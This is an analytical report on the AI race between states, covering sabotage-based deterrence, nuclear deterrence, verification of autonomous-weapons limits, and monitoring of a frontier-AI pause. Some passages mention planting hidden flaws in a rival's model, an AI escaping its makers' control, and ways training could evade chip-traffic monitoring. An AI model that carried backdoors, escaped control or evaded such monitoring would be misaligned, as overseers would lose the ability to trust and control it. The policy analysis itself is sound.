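A government could bury its data centres or spread a model's training across many sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that it could do so in time. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

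Abecassis is less confident about sabotage. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit, and AI chips are spread among more operators and come in more varieties than the centrifuges did. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen sabotage or even missile strikes stop AI development. He admits the sample is small.

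Sabotage may work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into an American model, or claim that it had. American commanders would then have to wonder whether they could trust the model with their weapons, and most of the military advantage would come from using it that way.

Good defences could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

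### Where the red line is

Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden act without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is. The threat must be feasible and believable. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain by crossing the line, and the state must take that harm into account. He thinks MAIM has the most trouble meeting the conditions about the line.

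Automated research is likely to arrive gradually, so a government could move towards it in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. A company that builds a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than they do. Developers can also improve a model long after training by giving it new tools.

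Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation by itself would be a fairly clear line. They also argue that deterrence can work when the line is blurry. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO countries, who are more cautious because they can't be sure what would get them shot down.

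These examples involve events that governments can see. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a jet has crossed its border, but it may not know when a rival's researchers have automated their work. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

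He would rather draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. This would make deterrence easier to enforce, but it would also hold back medical research and many other uses that nobody considers a threat.

### Would sabotage start a war?

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage another state's AI "unilateral and coercive". They worry that a government might attack too early because of faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, frightened governments would consider attacking a superintelligence project even if no one had written a theory about it, and talks and an escalation ladder would at least make them slower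 to attack.

That is right about a government that has already decided to act, but a doctrine can also change what governments are willing to consider. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will come to accept sabotage as a normal response, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. If that happens, states may carry out some attacks they otherwise wouldn't have, including some based on bad intelligence.

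*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to expect restraint. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it doesn't exist yet, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that believed an intelligence explosion was under way might take the same risk. A crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be likely to raise fears of both nuclear war and a rival's intelligence explosion.

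A weaker state may be more dangerous than a stronger one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has little AI of its own, might prefer open war if it gave up hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work, with China threatening sabotage and the United States leading in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. In his model, all three must hold for MAIM to work, which gives it about a 25 percent chance. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 percent. The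 estimates are one analyst's judgement.

### Could progress outrun the response?

The response window is the time a state has to act after it detects a breakout and before the breakout becomes decisive. Suppose a recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence. If spies need three months to notice and governments spend four months on talks and small attacks, five months remain for stronger action. If the recursion takes six weeks, it finishes before the spies notice, leaving no time to respond.

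Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years. Abecassis thinks it could plausibly go too fast for rivals to identify and stop. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both views rest on little evidence. If it turned out to be very fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier line, which brings them close to Abecassis's position.

A slow recursion would also be a problem for the theory. Delaney notes that a rival able to copy or steal each advance would never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. Delaney and Peter Wildeford based an earlier objection, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, on the same point. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney and Wildeford doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead when the countries were only months apart. MAIM therefore makes most sense if progress is fast enough to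 leave rivals behind but slow enough for them to see it happening.

### Would nuclear weapons deny the leader its victory?

Building superintelligence may not give a state a decisive advantage, because a rival that can still destroy its cities is hard to conquer. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND. He argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

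Delaney also describes practical obstacles to disabling a rival's nuclear weapons. A country can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, which makes it much harder to hack. Swarms of tiny drones might jam missile launchers, but they would be unlikely to reach every one. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each of a rival's 500 warheads, five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be below 1 percent. Few governments would risk the destruction of five of their cities to gain supremacy.

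The calculation assumes that each warhead fails or survives independently of the others. An AI might do better than a human planner by finding a flaw in a command system that every warhead depends on, which could let it disable them all at once. A defender can reduce this danger by keeping separate systems that share no parts, but would have to find the common flaws before the attacker did.

Another reason for doubt is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. The triple-risk paper compares human speculation about it to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon gives the threat less weight because of this vagueness, since we can't usefully define something we can't conceive of. The paper answers that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points are fair, so the probability of the threat remains very uncertain.

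Nuclear weapons also deter only acts that seem serious enough to justify a nuclear war. A country with superintelligence could, without ever attacking its rival, let its economy and conventional forces grow until the rival had to accept its terms on trade, territory and technology, with no single demand large enough to justify a launch. Retaliation also would not be much of a threat to an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

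If Fearon is right, the winner would gain a rich country's advantages, not a conqueror's, and much of the case for both racing to dominance and MAIM disappears. But governments would have to believe him for this to change their behavior, and Washington's fears for its land-based missiles in the 1970s suggest that some would not. In a crisis, a government that wrongly feared for its nuclear forces could be almost as quick to fire as one whose fears were justified.

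### The case against racing at all

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, appeared in October 2026. It argues that a country that races for superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Losing control would harm the winner as much as anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this paper isn't independent support for it.

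Its main target is a plan that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, then use part of it to make the AI safe and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A clear leader in *Racing to the Precipice* also uses its lead to be more careful. Rendall and his co-authors object that the plan assumes China would let the United States get there first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Even if all this went well, an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

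They also doubt that China is in the race. China's public statements don't suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A secret Chinese project would look much the same from outside, so these facts are weak evidence about China's intentions. They are better evidence that the United States doesn't yet act as if its survival depended on winning.

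Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before human-level AI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead and governments may miscalculate, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. MAIM would prolong that period, which counts against it if she is right. But moving faster helps only if the world is safer after human-level AI arrives than before, and a country that had just fallen hopelessly behind might not accept that calmly.

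Rendall and his colleagues would put more effort into safety research and share the results with rivals, even without a treaty, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States had a similar reason to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for techniques that only prevent accidents, but many AI safety techniques also make a system better at doing what its owner wants, and a defence ministry would hesitate to give those to an enemy.

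## Verifying limits on autonomous weapons

The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software. For example, a small attack drone with a camera, a radio, a computer board and an explosive charge could run one program that finds a truck, sends the picture to its operator and waits, or another that finds the truck and dives at it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that an army might make a drone that waits for approval attack by itself by flipping a software switch.

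An inspector who took a drone apart could see how much explosive it carries and how powerful its computer is. With the army's permission, the inspector could also read its software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject that as much too intrusive. A clean result would mean little anyway, because the army could upload different software as soon as the inspector left.

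A missing part, such as a communication link, can be more informative. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant link. Some of Russia's V2U drones had none, so nobody could have approved their targets in flight. But a missing link doesn't prove that a weapon selects its own targets, since a cruise missile can also fly without one after a person has chosen its target before launch.

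### When inspections help an attacker

More access would help the inspector, but it could also help an attacker, because visitors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully account for the rarity of such agreements, since a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect.

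In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. An agreement has to meet two conditions, and the first is that the watching state detects cheating often enough. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the other state complies when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance of detection, and *k* is the programme's cost. *G* is the gain from having the new weapons instead of being caught and punished, and *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying. The left side is the reward the cheat should expect to lose, because the rival learns of the cheating either when the weapons are finished or by detecting the programme first.

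Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of success, the rival must detect at least 37.5 percent of cheating. If the chance is 30 percent, the minimum rises to about 71 percent.

The second condition sets an upper limit on inspections, because they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces. Suppose inspections reach that limit when they detect half of all cheating. In the first case, any detection rate between 37.5 and 50 percent would work. In the second, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some detection rate would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

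The formula is probably too optimistic for autonomous weapons. It assumes that everyone notices when a secret programme succeeds, which is reasonable for a new missile. But software hidden on drones that the army already owns could go unnoticed until a war.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore reassured no one, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany weak. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count.

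Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure indicates the stakes in these cases, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

Governments also use verification as an excuse to reject arms control. Kissinger did so with the MIRV ban, and Altmann says opponents of arms control have sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to avoid arguing against it openly. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that they probably aren't today. Good technical methods can't make them willing, but they do make it harder to claim that an agreement is unverifiable.

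### Why drones are especially hard to limit

Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from civilian ones and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The second feature matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology also learns about much else.

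| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | States avoid or restrict inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | States accept close inspection: nuclear material | "Dead zone": drones since 2006, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites |

The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian but could not easily prove harmless. Inspections might have helped, but according to a 1984 American report quoted in *Dual Use Deception*, the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

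Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too. They place only five technologies there, and they assigned the categories themselves, so the pattern may not always hold. A technology can also change category. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed partly for that reason. Once the missiles went into silos, satellites could tell them apart from space rockets. Military and civilian drones, by contrast, have become harder to tell apart as cheap civilian models became good enough for war.

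Vaynman and Volpe advise states to agree on limits to how they use such technologies, because limits on what they own are so hard to check. But a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### What an agreement could check

| Measure | What it verifies | What it reveals | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or count visible hardware | How many armed drones a site holds | The layout of bases and the size of the force | Hide drones, or arm civilian ones later |
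| Ban attacks without human control | Nothing in advance | Little | Deny the attack was autonomous |
| Seal a record of each attack | Afterwards, that a person gave the order | When attacks took place, and details of those checked | Omit attacks or stage the records |
| Share test standards | That one version of the software passed | The weapon's strengths and weaknesses | Deploy another version |
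| Give notice of exercises and explain incidents | That a state's account fits other evidence | Types of weapon and some plans | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident |

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the simplest to verify. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings of anything with no cockpit. Altmann would prefer this but thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries own armed drones and won't give them up soon. Another problem is that his list of visible features suits large aircraft. An FPV drone has no bomb bay, and a soldier can strap explosives to a civilian model shortly before using it.

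Inspectors would also need access to factories and bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, though it focuses on new weapons of mass destruction. It names political will and loss of privacy as the likely barriers, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

#### Banning a use

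Several bans work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann say that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on "dumdum" bullets, which expand inside the body. But armies gave up little by accepting those bans, whereas an army that gives up autonomous attack loses a way to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radios.

Some violations would be visible on the battlefield. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. If a unit with six operators used 60 drones to hit 60 separate targets within ten seconds, for example, its commander would need to explain how people had controlled the strikes. Wreckage helps too, as it did with the Zaporizhzhia drone, but only if investigators can read the code. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes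 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

A ban on use also has to define human control. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator must move a cursor over the target, or can just say "Go" when the machine presents one. They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Many armies would resist this, since systems like Maven are meant to save people from going through the raw data.

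### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone won't attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered an attack. The operator's console would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state would keep these records.

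The console would then compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A "glass box", named for its hardware and software being open to everyone, would store the hash with the time of the order. A second box on the weapon would log when it fired and receive the hash from the console by radio. If the weapon fired before the console issued the order, the operator can't have caused the shot.

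Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, they would request some of the original files and check that each still produced the same code.

The scheme would require few extra resources, because armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. Ukraine recorded 819,000 strikes in 2025, and storing a hash of 32 bytes, a common length, for each one would take about 26 megabytes. The scheme would also reveal much less than an inspection of the software. A thief who stole the database would find that the hashes were only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann say, but the times stored with them would show when and how often an army attacked.

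#### How many records to check

Suppose an army carried out 200 attacks with drones and ten of them broke the rule.

| What the army recorded | Files checked at random | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 attacks | 20 | 66% |
| All 200 attacks | 40 | 90% |
| All but five of the violations | 20 | 42% |
| None of the violations | Any number | 0% |

Random checks work even in a very large war, because the number of files inspectors need depends mostly on how common violations are. If 5 percent of 819,000 strikes broke the rule, checking 59 files would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one strike in 1,000 did, inspectors would need about 3,000 files for the same chance. If they checked far fewer, an army could carry out hundreds of autonomous attacks without being caught.

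These figures assume that the records are complete and genuine. To make them complete, Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon and periodically inspecting its glass box. At its 2025 rate of production, Ukraine would have had to register more than 12,000 drones a day. An army could keep some drones off the register and use those for autonomous attacks.

Most small attack drones destroy themselves and their glass boxes on impact. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both codes. But both codes would then come from a console the army controls, so they would be a weaker check on each other. Jamming could also stop the drone from sending the data.

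Proving that a record is genuine is harder still. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the console sealed it, but the file could have been false from the start. For example, a soldier could press a button on camera whenever the computer had already chosen a target. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Inspectors might still be able to use the records to detect the most careless approvals, such as an operator confirming 60 targets in ten minutes, or about one every ten seconds.

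In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann claim that such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter every state from cheating. Altmann was more cautious in 2024, when he wrote that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically. The scheme is promising, but its weaknesses will remain unknown until someone tries to fool a working version.

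### Tests, notices and incidents

States already test their own weapons. According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, during procurement armed forces specify how people will interact with a weapon, review whether it is legal and check it. Rivals could agree on a common test, such as 1,000 trials in which a drone must hold fire until a person approves, including some with its radio jammed. If the drone passed every trial, its true failure rate in those conditions would probably be below 0.3 percent.

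Passing a test would be weak evidence of how a weapon behaves in other conditions. Under the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent measurement, and that methods for looking inside neural networks aren't yet good enough to convince all experts. Even modest standards are hard to agree on. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that before the March 2026 session in Geneva, some participants complained that the draft text had dropped agreed language on reliability and traceability.

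Gubrud and Altmann also hoped that testing would expose secret programmes, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs to be tested on a large scale. A state can now pass off such tests as trials of terminal guidance. In Ukraine's trial in September 2026, pilots took their hands off the controls once the drones had locked on. A test of drones that chose their own targets might look much the same in satellite images.

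One advantage of shared standards over a ban is that a state benefits from following them even if its rival cheats, because an army that finds a dangerous fault in its weapons protects its own soldiers first.

Confidence-building measures require less of states than a treaty limit, because they make states more open with each other without capping any weapon. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and sizes of each type of remotely operated weapon, as European states did for tanks, and accept observers at exercises. He also suggests that states could try sealed records before any ban exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

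That could help after an accident. Fujimoto and Benz worry that a state whose AI weapon fires by mistake won't be able to explain the failure convincingly, or promise that it won't happen again. If a border drone fired without orders, its owner could hand over the sealed file, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since it was sealed. The rival might still suspect that the owner had staged the file, and the explanation would come too late to stop a 30-second exchange of fire. The explanation could still matter over the following days, while both governments decided whether to retaliate.

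### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Two treaties on older weapons take different approaches to verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans germ weapons but has no formal verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), OPCW inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare companies' records with their annual declarations. Any member can also request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another.

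Vaynman and Volpe's categories help explain why chemical weapons have an inspection system and biological weapons don't. Military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish in both fields, but chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armed forces, so inspections put few other military secrets at risk. Chemical companies had more to lose, and they pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. Modern biotechnology, by contrast, has many military and civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz add that decades of talks have failed to produce an inspection system because so many governments, companies and laboratories now do biological research.

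The Soviet Union signed the biological convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in public but had no right to inspect the site. The convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

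After a Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, American and British leaders pressed Gorbachev mostly in private, since they wanted his cooperation on other matters, and the Soviet Union faced no formal penalty. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but these stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to visitors.

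Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after one attack, and struck again with Britain and France a year later after another. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

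Inspections thus removed a large stockpile and made later violations much harder to deny, but they did not make punishment quick or reliable. Three governments acting on their own carried out the missile strikes, and the penalty under the treaty came four years after the 2017 attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the OPCW system with "clear consequences for noncompliance", which overstates this record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

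The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The private pressure on Gorbachev fits that description. The United States did leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 over Russian cheating, but only five years after publicly accusing Russia of it.

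Evidence that a state had broken an agreement on autonomous weapons, such as a missing file or an operator who approved targets too quickly, would be more ambiguous than a sarin sample is under a chemical weapons ban. Members could prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance that refusing to hand over a file is a violation. They could also match the penalty to the offence, for example by letting rivals suspend the rule requiring human control for one type of drone for six months. A government might use a limited penalty like this, but it would hesitate to restart the whole arms race over ten bad records out of 200.

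## Verifying a pause in frontier AI: how long an agreement can hold

Inspectors can't tell which software a drone will run in a war, but they can find the buildings where companies train the most capable general AI models. Some researchers would therefore limit these "frontier" models instead of weapons.

A pause in frontier AI would matter to armed forces because they now use commercial models, and because a state that automated AI research might gain a lasting lead. It would affect drone warfare much less, because drone guidance software runs on small, cheap computers.

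### Why chips are easier to inspect than weapon software

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at $40,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $400 million. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute because delays and limited memory make a large group of them much less useful than their combined speed suggests. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant generates.

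Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. An inspector can therefore track the chips from the factory onward, which isn't possible with a weapon's software.

Inspectors can count a state's chips without learning much about how it would fight, but they learn more by checking what the chips are doing. Such checks inside a data centre therefore face the same trade-off between transparency and security that hampers weapons inspections.

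### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such an agreement. It calls the proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then raise the permitted level of AI together. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal at the most basic level.

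The checks build on each other. This outline draws on Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author also wrote some of the plan's text.

1. Each government declares its AI chips and where they are.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with the sales records of chip companies. The planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.
3. Auditors at the factories make sure that new chips go only to licensed customers.
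4. Both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is working and that nobody has tampered with it.
5. Companies train new models only in these data centres, and they make their research public.

The monitoring equipment has to distinguish training a new model from running an approved one. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, while chips that answer users mostly send text. Auditors could therefore limit how much data each rack of chips can send. A full update to a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte, which a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send. Auditors could also record the data centre's traffic and rerun the computations behind a random sample on a separate computer, to confirm that the approved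 model produced it.

Neither method is ready for use in verifying a treaty. Engineers have already trained models with much less communication between chips, and the computer that reruns the samples could leak company secrets or users' conversations.

| Check | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control over who gets new chips | American export controls, but no joint control with China |
| Tracing chips already sold | Company sales records, but no joint count |
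| Chips that report their own location | A White House recommendation from July 2025 |
| Inspections of each other's data centres | None between the United States and China |
| Equipment that monitors what chips are doing | Early prototypes |

TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) noted that the White House had left the details of location checks open. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years, but that may be optimistic. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

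### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If both countries agree to pause and one secretly continues, the other has to find out and restart before it loses its position. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how much time the other country would have to do this and how that time changes during the pause.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to its rivals. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

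A simplified version with round numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 of them from diffusion and 3.3 from its own research. If it kept up that speed, it would catch a halted leader in six months. But diffusion shrinks along with the gap, so after six months the follower still has 31 points to go. The catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

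where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. With *δ* at 0.133 and *u* at 4, the follower needs about 12 months.

Gan also runs a fuller model in which better AI speeds up research. In this model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's early progress, and the catch-up time is again 12 months. Gan calculated the 81 percent, which nobody has measured, as the share diffusion would have to supply to fit the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. In the simpler formula, a four-month lag would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent.

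### Why the time runs down

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause would need 8.61 months to catch the leader, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.74 months.

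*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* raises the same concern about a badly managed pause and compares the accumulated compute to "dry tinder" that could make later progress faster and more dangerous.

Gan counts the response window from the start of a breakout (a secret advance past the agreed limit), so the window has to cover both detecting the breakout and deciding to restart. If restarting takes no time, the window equals the follower's catch-up time. An inspection system that needs ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

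### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan gives the two countries these payoffs before they pay for monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with assumed payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4. The countries split control equally unless one develops AI while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI reduces it by 0.8. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

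A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival catches it in time and restarts, both are back in the race and each gets 1.0. With a probability *p* of being caught, cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* ≤ 2.5, or *p* ≥ 0.32.

Inspectors therefore need about a one-in-three chance of catching a breakout within the response window. As the window shrinks, they have to work harder to maintain that chance. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 minus 1.0) and won't accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that.

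| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

At the assumed price, spending 1.5 on monitoring is enough to reach the required chance of detection in 6.89 months. The window becomes shorter than 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would do better to leave the agreement than to pay for it. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but only at a price the countries would refuse.

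Halving the price of monitoring cuts the necessary window to 3.45 months, and the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause has so little time left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the price raises the necessary window to 13.79 months. The follower's window is only 12 months even at the start, so the countries never reach an agreement.

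An agreement also lasts longer if it requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can confirm it, because cooperation becomes less dangerous and therefore more valuable. To model this, Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. This assumes the extra inspections cost little.

This level of monitoring deters cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Under Gan's formula, a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater within 12 months would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A defence ministry might not accept a treaty that relied on its rival making the same calculation.

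Even affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If a country expects its rival to cheat, it gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 if it catches the rival in time and 0.6 if it doesn't. Both countries could therefore sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still cheat. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in the repeated game with slow detection.

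### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with strong research of its own doesn't, and its research also benefits more from the growing stock of compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and used no diffusion, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.89 months needed for an agreement to begin at the baseline price of monitoring, though an agreement could begin at half that price.

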